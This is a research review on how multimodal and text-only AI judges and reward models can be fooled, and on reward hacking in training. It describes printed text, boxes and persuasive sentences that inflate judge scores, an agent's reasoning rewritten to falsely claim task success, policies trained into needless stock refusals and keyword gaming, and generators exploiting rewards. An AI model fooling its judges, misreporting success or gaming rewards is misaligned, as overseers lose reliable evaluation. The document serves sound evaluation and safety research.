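Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether edits that add nothing of substance to an image can raise a judge's score. They built FRAME, a benchmark of 500 generated images, 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for each image, such as a request for three flamingos drinking in a meadow. DALL-E 3 then generated the images, often from a version of the instruction with some details changed, so the matches range from good to poor. Human annotators scored how well each image matched the original instruction.

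The team then edited the images in eight ways. Three edits print text on the image, either the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction. The other five draw boxes around the main objects, brighten the image, adjust its mid-tones, add a black border, or apply a beauty filter to faces. Eight judges scored the images from 0 to 5. No edit makes an image match its instruction better, so a sound judge would score the edited image the same as the original or lower.

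Hwang and colleagues count an edit as successful if it raises a judge's average score in a domain. Some edits don't suit every domain, which leaves 34 combinations of edit and domain per judge. Edits succeeded in 23 of these (67.65%) with GPT-4o and 22 (64.71%) with GPT-4o-mini. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the eight judges, ahead of the larger GPT-4o.

These shares are probably too high. For most edits, the team tried several versions, such as five positions for the text or 16 levels of brightness, and reported only the most effective one, so an edit with no real effect could succeed by luck. Even so, GPT-4o's average fell in all five domains when the image included the words "Reference Image", so it may have penalised that label.

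Printing the whole instruction on the image had the most consistent effect. It raised the average score of all eight judges in all five domains. The table shows six of the judges in three domains, before and after the edit:

| Judge | Animals | Indoor scenes | Outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.17 → 1.24 | 1.78 → 1.89 | 2.81 → 2.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 → 0.72 | 1.14 → 1.64 | 2.37 → 2.71 |
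| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 → 1.94 | 2.69 → 3.06 | 3.25 → 3.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.12 → 2.24 | 2.95 → 3.17 | 3.34 → 3.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.83 → 1.74 | 1.11 → 2.30 | 2.86 → 3.99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.17 → 4.56 | 4.51 → 4.73 | 4.32 → 4.89 |

Picking the best of five positions might explain GPT-4.1's gains of about 0.1 points, but hardly LLaVA-1.5's gains of around a point.

The boxes came in only one version, so their results don't have this problem. They raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Qwen's average fell slightly. GPT-4o's original scores were well below the average of 2.48 that people gave these images, so the boxes may have helped it detect objects it had missed. The higher score is still a problem when judges rank image generators, because a developer could move up the ranking by adding boxes.

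The effect persisted when the judge compared two images. The team generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five domains, the first set won no more often than the second. After the team printed the instruction on the first set only, that set won more often in all four of those domains.

Warnings in the prompt didn't help much either. When the prompt told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes, the printed instruction still raised its scores by 5.3%, compared with 5.8% without the warning and 6.0% when the judge reasoned step by step. With the warning, the judge's average score for unedited images also fell from 1.36 to 1.27, so the warning seems to have made it stricter with all images.

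Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that optimised changes too small for people to notice also raise judges' scores for image quality and safety.

### Newer evidence on text and boxes

The judges in FRAME are old. The newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Later studies have tested related edits on other tasks.

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) examines models that decide whether an image is real or AI-generated. For each model, the researchers took 100 images it had misclassified and added text supporting the correct answer. The most effective kind of text corrected 74% of one model's mistakes and 61% of another's, while random text corrected 38% and 15%. Random text may have helped because every image started out misclassified, so any change to a model's answer could only improve its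 result. The gap between the two kinds of text shows that the models used the meaning of the words. The text-on-image test in *MM-JudgeBias* can't show whether such text helps an image, because its measure treats higher and lower scores alike.

Cai and colleagues tested 12 judges on 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with a right and a wrong answer, and attached an explanation to every answer. In one version, they also drew a red box around the object named in the answer and told the judge that the box marked the answer's visual evidence. With the boxes, the judges rejected 50.3% of wrong answers, down from 57.5% without them. The rejection rate fell most for the three Gemma models, by 15 to 18 points, while the three strongest judges rejected slightly more wrong answers with the boxes. Gemma 3-27B's rate fell from 59.2% to 41.7%, whereas GPT-5.4's rose from 81.7% to 83.3% and Gemini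 3.1 Pro's from 90.8% to 91.7%.

### Persuasive language and text-only judges

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as FRAME, studies persuasion in written answers. For up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks, GPT-4o wrote solutions that contained deliberate errors. Fourteen text-only judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

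The sentences made seven kinds of appeal. "Consistency" meant referring to the judge's supposed past approval of similar work, "reciprocity" meant asking for a fair return on the writer's effort, and "identity" meant linking agreement to the judge's role as a logical evaluator. The other four were citing an expert ("authority"), praising the judge ("flattery"), citing wide agreement ("majority"), and mentioning difficult circumstances ("pity").

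Detailed results for four of the judges on six benchmarks give 24 cases per appeal. The published averages include only the cases in which the score rose, so the last column adds an average over all 24, calculated from the same results:

| Appeal | Cases with a higher score | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
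| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

These effects are small. A 3% rise on a score of 3.5 is about 0.1 points. Appeals to pity and to the majority lowered scores on average. Judges reacted differently to the same appeal. Citing an expert raised GPT-3.5's average on all six benchmarks but lowered GPT-4o's on five of them. Combining appeals had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised the scores of Qwen2.5-14B by 5.8% to 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone.

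In a pairwise test, Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to each of 100 maths questions. Adding the consistency appeal to the first solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. The second solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins. With only 100 questions, some of this shift could be due to chance.

Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals, including those to consistency, but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often repeated the persuasive language in its justification.

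### False claims of success and multimodal judges

Two studies of multimodal judges come close to testing self-praise, though neither isolates it. The first, *Gaming the Judge* (2026), tested nine judges that used an AI agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning to decide whether it had completed a task on a website. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning in 800 such records. In one example, an agent that should have picked 30 March clicked on 31 March. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent claimed that it had selected the 30th and that the system had confirmed the date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

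Inventing progress in this way raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o accepted from about 29% to 56%, an increase of 27.3 points. A more confident tone without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Poor vision was only part of the problem, since inventing progress still added 17.5 points when GPT-4o received written descriptions of the screenshots.

Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points. But strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, also made judges reject more successful attempts, in some cases by 10 to 20 points.

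Cai and colleagues ran the second study, in which 14 judges graded answers to questions about medical images, charts and everyday pictures. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and the researchers varied only the text that came with them:

| Text added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
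| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic assurance of careful analysis | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation of a different answer | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Persuasive appeals added nothing, on average, to a plain explanation. A plain explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points. The drop was 13.9 points with an expert's endorsement, 11.8 with an authority's and 14.3 with compliments. All of these texts also gave reasons for the answer, so the reasons may have caused most of the drop.

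The generic assurance is closer to bare self-praise, describing a careful, systematic examination of the image without giving specific reasons. Judges became slightly more likely to reject the answer, which suggests empty praise may not help much with these judges. But the assurance expressed only "moderate confidence", so a firm claim that an expert had verified the answer could have a different effect.

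The two rejection rates also show how explanations affect judges. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers, $d'$, from its general reluctance to accept them, $c$:

$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\big]$$

$R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Plain explanations lowered $c$ by an average of 0.39 but changed $d'$ by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. Judges therefore became more lenient on average without becoming clearly worse at telling right from wrong. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points because more right answers also passed, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect.

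Some judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with a plain explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's also rose. Among the ten judges tested with warnings, persuasive explanations had cut the rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Warning the judges that the explanation might be persuasive raised it only to 25.2%. Telling them to be conservative raised it to 30.4%, but they also rejected more right answers.

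### The same answer with and without praise

A benchmark can measure how self-praise affects a judge by having the judge score the same answer twice, in separate calls, with a sentence of praise added the second time. The image, the question and the rest of the answer stay the same, so the score should not change. For the train photograph, one version would wrongly state that the train has six cars, and the other would add that an expert had confirmed the count. If the score rises from 5 to 7, the endorsement has raised it by two points.

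The extra length could also affect the score, so a third version should add a neutral sentence of similar length. If $s$ is the judge's score, $p$ the praise and $n$ the neutral sentence, the effect of the praise is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s(v,q,a+p) - s(v,q,a+n)\big].$$

A positive $\Delta$ means praise raises scores on average. A negative value is less worrying, since a judge may reasonably penalise an unsupported claim of expert approval. Because rises and falls can cancel out, the benchmark should also report how often each occurs, separately for right and wrong answers. A rise for right answers matters too, because it favours models that praise their own answers over equally accurate ones that don't.

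In pairwise tests, self-praise should appear in the better answer as often as in the worse one, so that a reward model can't use it to predict the label. The model's verdict should stay the same whichever answer contains the praise.

Images need the same kind of control. A printed label might cover a mistake, such as an extra train car, and make the image match its prompt better. The neutral version should have a label of the same size in the same place, and the prompt should not ask for any text in the image.

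As with other stability tests, passing means little unless the judge can also tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge could pass just by marking down answers that contain certain words, such as "verified". To detect this, the benchmark could include a photograph of a certificate stamped "verified", with a question about which word is on the stamp.

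## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed judge

A policy in training learns to write more of whatever its judge scores highly, which can include wrong answers unlike any in the benchmark used to test the judge. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues report that higher scores tend to mean better answers early in training, but that strong optimisation then usually pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

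### How a judge with 98% accuracy can mislead a policy

The standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from a reference model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1.

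Suppose a policy describes the train photograph correctly half the time. In 49% of cases it makes an ordinary mistake, and in 1% it writes a wrong answer full of confident, invented detail. The judge gives these answers 1, 0 and 3 points. If a benchmark pairs correct answers with wrong ones in the same proportions, the judge errs on only one pair in 50, so its accuracy is 98%. The formula gives these results after training:

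| Answer | Score | Before training | Mild optimisation (β = 1) | Stronger optimisation (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 50% | 66% | 45% |
| Ordinary mistake | 0 | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| Invented detail | 3 | 1% | 10% | 49% |

With mild optimisation, correct answers and invented details both become more common, so a developer who tracked only correct answers would miss the problem. With stronger optimisation, invented details replace correct answers. Pairwise accuracy does not reveal this risk because it does not measure how large the judge's rare errors are.

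### Success and failure rising together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the milder pattern in robots. They trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work. One task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's record of success as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, though the rise in failures could be chance. On a physical robot arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the original policy.

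Robometer had looked reliable before training. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time, but only 53.9% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. Wrong drawers made up about 17% of failures, so the accuracy $A$ on all other failures must satisfy

$$0.850 = 0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83\,A, \qquad A \approx 0.91.$$

Most failed attempts achieved little and were easy to score, which made it hard to see that Robometer performed close to chance on the one failure that looked like progress.

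Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. A developer can check for this before training by scoring a sample of the policy's outputs and looking for a type of failure with unusually high scores. They used the rule to predict which of three layouts would cause trouble in a second task, stacking cubes. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that layout, with no such increase in the other two. Someone has to identify the types of failure before running the check, so it can miss one that nobody thought of.

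### Three rewards for one safety task

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues, studies MLLMs mainly on a task called Safety VQA. The task gives a model an image and a request, which it should answer if harmless and refuse if risky. A large Qwen model sorted requests from existing safety benchmarks into benign, risky and ambiguous, and wrote a reference answer for each. The team first trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to imitate such answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards, R1 to R3. On this task the rewards are fixed rules instead of learned judges, so their flaws are easy to inspect.

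R1, the outcome-only reward, looks for stock refusal phrases and awards points according to the risk label. R2, the answer-aware reward, changes the points and also compares the answer with the reference:

| Request | R1: refuse / answer | R2: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

R1 makes refusal the safer bet. If a clear-cut request has a probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns more on average when

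$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

An uncertain policy therefore gains by refusing some requests that are probably harmless. R1 also does not assess what an answer says. All three rewards deduct 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 to answers of more than five words, so "This image shows an outdoor scene" would earn 1.54 points for any benign request, while a careful 60-word answer would earn 1.00.

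R2 halves the points for refusing or answering, $b(y)$, and adds up to 3 points for using words from the reference answer:

$$r_{\mathrm{R2}}(y) = 0.5\,b(y) + 3\sqrt{\mathrm{cov}(y, y_{\mathrm{ref}})} + \mathrm{reg}(y)$$

Here cov is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and reg covers the small adjustments for length and repetition. If $b(y)$ were the only reward, refusing would still be the better strategy once $p$ exceeded 0.36. The word comparison therefore probably does the most to discourage refusal on clear-cut requests, since a stock refusal shares few words with a helpful answer.

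### How much hacking each reward caused

Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the same family, served as the final arbiter. It received the image, the request, the risk label, the reference and the trained model's answer, and decided whether the answer was hacking. Its instructions covered needless refusals, stock refusals, and generic replies that ignored the request. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of answers it put in this category:

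$$\mathrm{RHR} = \Pr\big[\text{arbiter}(x, y_{\mathrm{RL}}) = \text{hacking}\big]$$

The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) counts only requests on which the training reward scores the new answer above the answer from before reinforcement learning, $y_{\mathrm{SFT}}$:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\text{arbiter}(x, y_{\mathrm{RL}}) = \text{hacking} \;\big|\; r(y_{\mathrm{RL}}) > r(y_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big]$$

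If NRFR is higher than RHR, hacking is more common among the answers that gained reward than among answers overall. This happened with both R1 and R2 in the smallest and largest models. Yao and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning created new failures, but NRFR alone can't prove this because it is calculated without checking whether the earlier answer had also failed.

The table shows RHR on 320 benign and risky requests:

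| Model size | R1, outcome-only | R2, answer-aware | R3, with keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with R2 instead of R1. Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model trained with R1.

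Comparing answers from before and after training gives better evidence that training did damage. The arbiter scored both from 0 to 10. With R1, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers got worse, but the arbiter labelled only 18.3% as hacking. So at least 36.6% got worse without being labelled as hacking, perhaps because they had become short and empty. With R2, the average score rose at every model size, but 26.4% of the 32B model's answers still got worse.

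The team also trained the 2B model to answer questions about charts, with a reward that checked only the format. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. This failure is milder than the needless refusals because accuracy did not fall, but a developer judging progress by the reward would have greatly overestimated it.

### The training algorithm

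The experiments above used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Yao and colleagues compared it with two other algorithms, RLOO and DAPO, using a deliberately absurd reward. It gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else. Across model sizes, RHR was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

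The way each algorithm calculates advantages helps explain why GRPO did better than RLOO. Suppose one of eight answers contains the magic sentence and the others each get a reward of −1. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers, which gives the answer with the magic sentence an advantage of 6. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives about 2.6. The smaller advantage slows the policy's move towards the stock refusal, and GRPO was the slowest to gain reward. It might also learn more slowly from a sound reward, so a fairer comparison would measure hacking after each algorithm had gained the same amount of reward.

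### Why keyword checks backfired

R3 adds two checks of visual evidence to R2. Before training, a model lists what each image shows, with about 19 entries per image. R3 rewards an answer for mentioning words on this list, $E$, and penalises content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. If $C(y)$ is the set of content words in the answer, the reward and the penalty are

$$e(y) = 1.5\sqrt{\frac{|C(y) \cap E|}{|E|}}, \qquad h(y) = 2.0 \cdot \frac{|C(y) \setminus (C(y_{\mathrm{ref}}) \cup E)|}{|C(y)|},$$

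and the total becomes $r_{\mathrm{R2}} + 0.5\,e - 0.8\,h$.

An answer that names everything on the list gains 0.75 points, whether or not it answers the question. For the train photograph, "train", "track" and "plants" would earn credit even if the answer gave the wrong number of cars. An answer can also lose points for correct details. If 30% of its content words are accurate but missing from both the list and the reference, the penalty is 0.48 points. So the policy can earn more by naming listed objects than by explaining what the image shows.

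RHR was higher with R3 than with R2 at all four sizes. The gaps were only 2.2 to 3.4 points, or about 7 to 11 answers out of 320, so any one of them could be due to chance. Their consistent direction makes a real effect more likely, and the formulas suggest a plausible cause.

For charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word lists with an MLLM that was given the image and judged whether it supported the answer's main claims. The prompt stated that just listing objects did not count. RHR fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. A model that reads whole claims can detect a wrong number next to the right noun, which a word list can't. But they tested the keyword check on safety requests and the model-based check on charts, so the change of task could explain some of the difference in results.

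### The arbiter's own blind spots

All these rates depend on Qwen3-VL-235B's judgments. A judge may favour models from its own family, but this should matter less when comparing two rewards, since both sets of answers come from the same family. Shared errors are a greater concern, because if the trained model and the arbiter misread a chart in the same way, the arbiter will miss the mistake.

R2 also has a built-in advantage because it trains models to use the reference's wording, and the arbiter is given that same reference when it judges whether an answer is hacking. Some of the improvement from R1 to R2 may therefore come from resembling the reference. Repeating the evaluation with an arbiter that isn't given the reference would check this.

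The chart result is the weakest, because Qwen3-VL-235B supplied the evidence reward during training and also made the final assessment. The drop from 10.0% to 8.5% could mean that the policy uses charts better, or only that its answers better fit that model's scoring. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may inherit the arbiter's biases. Human ratings of a few hundred answers, with the reward hidden from the raters, would show how serious the problem is.

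### Oversaturated colours and extra limbs

Image generators can exploit their rewards too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open image generator, against several rewards. HPS predicts which images people will like. GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects. ORM is an MLLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The study used each reward alone and also combined HPS with GDino.

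The models exploited all of the rewards. HPS led to striking but oversaturated colours, and GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Each reward, including the combination, also led to structural faults such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such faults. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than guessing. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so it usually did not reward the generator for avoiding faults. Combining the two adds little protection, because neither reliably detects a malformed object.

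The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic faults and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. An automatic procedure refined the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward preferred the sound image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to training raised realism, as rated by GPT-4o on a benchmark called WISE:

| Training reward | 1B model: alone → with ArtifactReward | 7B model: alone → with ArtifactReward |
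|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

A flawed reward can improve a weak image generator but harm a stronger one. Before reinforcement learning, realism was 0.36 for the 1B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. Every reward therefore raised the small model's realism despite the visible faults, while HPS and GDino alone lowered the larger model's.

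ArtifactReward usually lowered the ratings for beauty, partly because it discouraged exaggerated colours. It also picked the faulty image in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could push a generator towards the faults it misses. GPT-4o's ratings have the same limitation as Yao and colleagues' arbiter, because a model rather than a person judged what looked real.

### What VL-RewardBench's correlation shows

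VL-RewardBench (Li et al.) reports a more encouraging result. Two MLLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, and six judges chose among them. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly with how much their selections improved the results, at $r = 0.946$ for Qwen and $r = 0.914$ for LLaVA. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. MMMU-Pro has an answer key, so measuring these gains doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

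However, both correlations are based on only six judges. A standard 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.99 for the first correlation and 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. Both use the same judges, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. VL-RewardBench also shares questions with MMMU-Pro, so a judge that can solve them has an advantage in both tests. The correlation may be weaker on tasks that the benchmark doesn't cover.

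Best-of-N selection also puts little pressure on the judge. The policy doesn't change, so it can't learn which errors pay. The distance between the selected answers and the policy's usual ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N} = \log 8 - \frac{7}{8} \approx 1.2,$$

and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. The result supports using VL-RewardBench to choose a judge for picking among eight answers to exam questions. Li and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the judges, so it offers no direct evidence about safety under training.

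### Benchmark scores and results after training

Research on text-only reward models has made that comparison. In *RewardBench 2*, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Tulu averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks before this training. Four of the 17 show how the results diverged:

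| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The highest scorer was the best of these at selecting answers but barely improved the policy. A very low score did predict a bad result. Without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.7. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the high scorers that did badly were built on a different model from the policy or trained on different prompts, and the researchers identify this mismatch as the cause. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide any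 later decline from over-optimisation.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the mismatch by building ten reward models on the same language model and corrupting a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as flawed substitutes. They then measured how much a policy optimized against a substitute improved on the true reward, as a fraction of the improvement from optimizing the true reward directly. The substitutes' accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO, but substitutes with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Because the flaws came from random label changes, the experiment may understate the danger of a systematic error that a policy can learn to exploit.

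Accuracy at ranking five answers per prompt predicted the results slightly better than accuracy at comparing two. For PPO, the most informative comparisons were between one of the best answers and a middling one, probably because a trained policy writes mostly good answers and the judge must tell those apart. Taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the predictions. This is some evidence against the concern in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that answers from other models make benchmark accuracy misleading, but the test answers came from the policy before training, when it had not yet learned to exploit the judge.

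The most favourable evidence for accuracy comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which compared reward models' scores on several measures with human votes on the language models trained with them. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than any other measure tested. The language models were trained with DPO, which doesn't continually search for higher rewards, so training may have exposed fewer of the reward models' errors. A reward model's scores in its weaker areas also tended to predict the votes better than its average score, which fits the idea that a policy exploits the weakest area.

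Accuracy is also an imperfect guide because some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that a wrong score usually matters little if it is below the policy's average or if the policy almost never writes that answer. An error can even help, because scoring mediocre answers too low can stop a policy that often writes them from settling for them. The same mistake may therefore be harmless for one policy and damaging for another. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

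## Building a benchmark whose scores are hard to inflate

*VLRewardBench* (2025), the project page of VL-RewardBench, lists three requirements for a benchmark of multimodal reward models: varied tasks, cases hard enough to expose weaknesses, and objective labels. A benchmark can meet all three and still give credit to a judge that ignores the image. Preventing this requires decisions at five stages: items, labels, scoring, controls and release. Existing benchmarks use many of the necessary parts, but no main benchmark for judges combines them.

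### One question, two answers, two images

The central item has one question, two answers and two images, and each answer is right for only one of the images. For example, the question might be "How many cars does the train have?", with the answers "Four" and "Six". One photograph shows a train with four cars, and the other shows a similar train with six. The judge sees each photograph once with each answer order, which makes four separate calls. It earns credit for the item only if all four verdicts are right.

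| Judge | Four cars, "Four" first | Four cars, "Six" first | Six cars, "Four" first | Six cars, "Six" first | Single verdicts | Full items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the cars | right | right | right | right | 100% | 100% |
| Always prefers "Four" | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the first answer | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 16 |

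A judge that ignores the image can't beat 1 in 16 by varying its choices. Suppose it picks "Four" with probability $p$ when that answer comes first and $r$ when it comes second. If its verdicts are independent, it passes with probability

$$p\,r\,(1-p)(1-r) \le \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

The limit covers every text-only shortcut, including length, detail and confident tone, because the wording is the same for both photographs.

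A judge can still beat 1 in 16 without reading the image correctly. Suppose the order of the answers doesn't affect it, but it picks "Four" for bright photographs and "Six" for dark ones. It would then give the right verdicts on about one item in four by luck. A scalar reward model with random scores has the same chance. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives this 25% baseline for an older test with the same structure. A judge with stable verdicts therefore has to score clearly above 25%, not just above 6.25%.

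The verdicts also help diagnose failures. Of the 16 possible patterns, one is fully correct, one is fully wrong, two show a fixed preference for one answer, two show a fixed preference for one position, and the other ten are mixed. Reversing a bad judge's verdicts doesn't work if the judge has a fixed preference, because the original gets two of the four verdicts wrong and the reversed version gets the other two wrong.

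For judges of generated images, the same item works with two prompts and two images, each of which matches one prompt.

### From question answering to judging

Balanced image pairs come from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), people edited clipart scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question changed. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to photographs. In the original dataset, "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a". To balance the dataset, workers looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given no images scored 48% on the original dataset and 41% on the balanced one. It could still score 41% because each question earned credit separately.

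Each of the 400 items in *Winoground* (2022) has two images and two captions with overlapping wording, and a model gets credit only if it prefers the right caption for both images. The strictest score also requires each caption to score higher with its own image than with the other one. This would be unfair to most scalar reward models, because changing the image changes the prompt, and their scores aren't comparable across prompts.

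*NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two images with two questions and counts the group as correct only if all four answers are right. OpenAI's o3 got 86.1% of single answers right but only 55.1% of groups, while people got 92.1% of groups. Four independent answers with 86.1% accuracy would all be right 55.0% of the time, so o3's drop doesn't reveal a separate weakness. More importantly, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on *NaturalBench* when it was trained, without images, on the questions and answers from half of the benchmark and tested on the other half. The same procedure took it well above chance on an older benchmark.

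Ye and colleagues prove that if credit requires getting both members of a pair right, a model that gives the same answer whatever the image scores zero. In their experiments, replacing the test images with grey rectangles reduced accuracy to exactly zero on questions that required finding an unnamed point in a plot.

Among tests of judges, the most similar is Khanbayov and Kurban's, which edits images so that a false claim becomes true. *MM-JudgeBias* replaces images with random ones, which don't make another answer right. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) requires correct verdicts in both answer orders on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, but with only one image. Requiring a judge to get all four verdicts right is a new proposal that combines changed images with swapped answer orders.

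Showing a model each pair of answers in both orders can greatly change its score. In *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in 85.69% of pairs in one order and 10.20% in the other. If it had needed to pick the better answer in both orders to get credit, it could have scored at most 10.20%.

### Finding the images

The workers Goyal and colleagues hired found no suitable photograph to pair with the original for 22% of the questions, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. A benchmark made only of paired images would therefore contain too many common objects and easily varied details.

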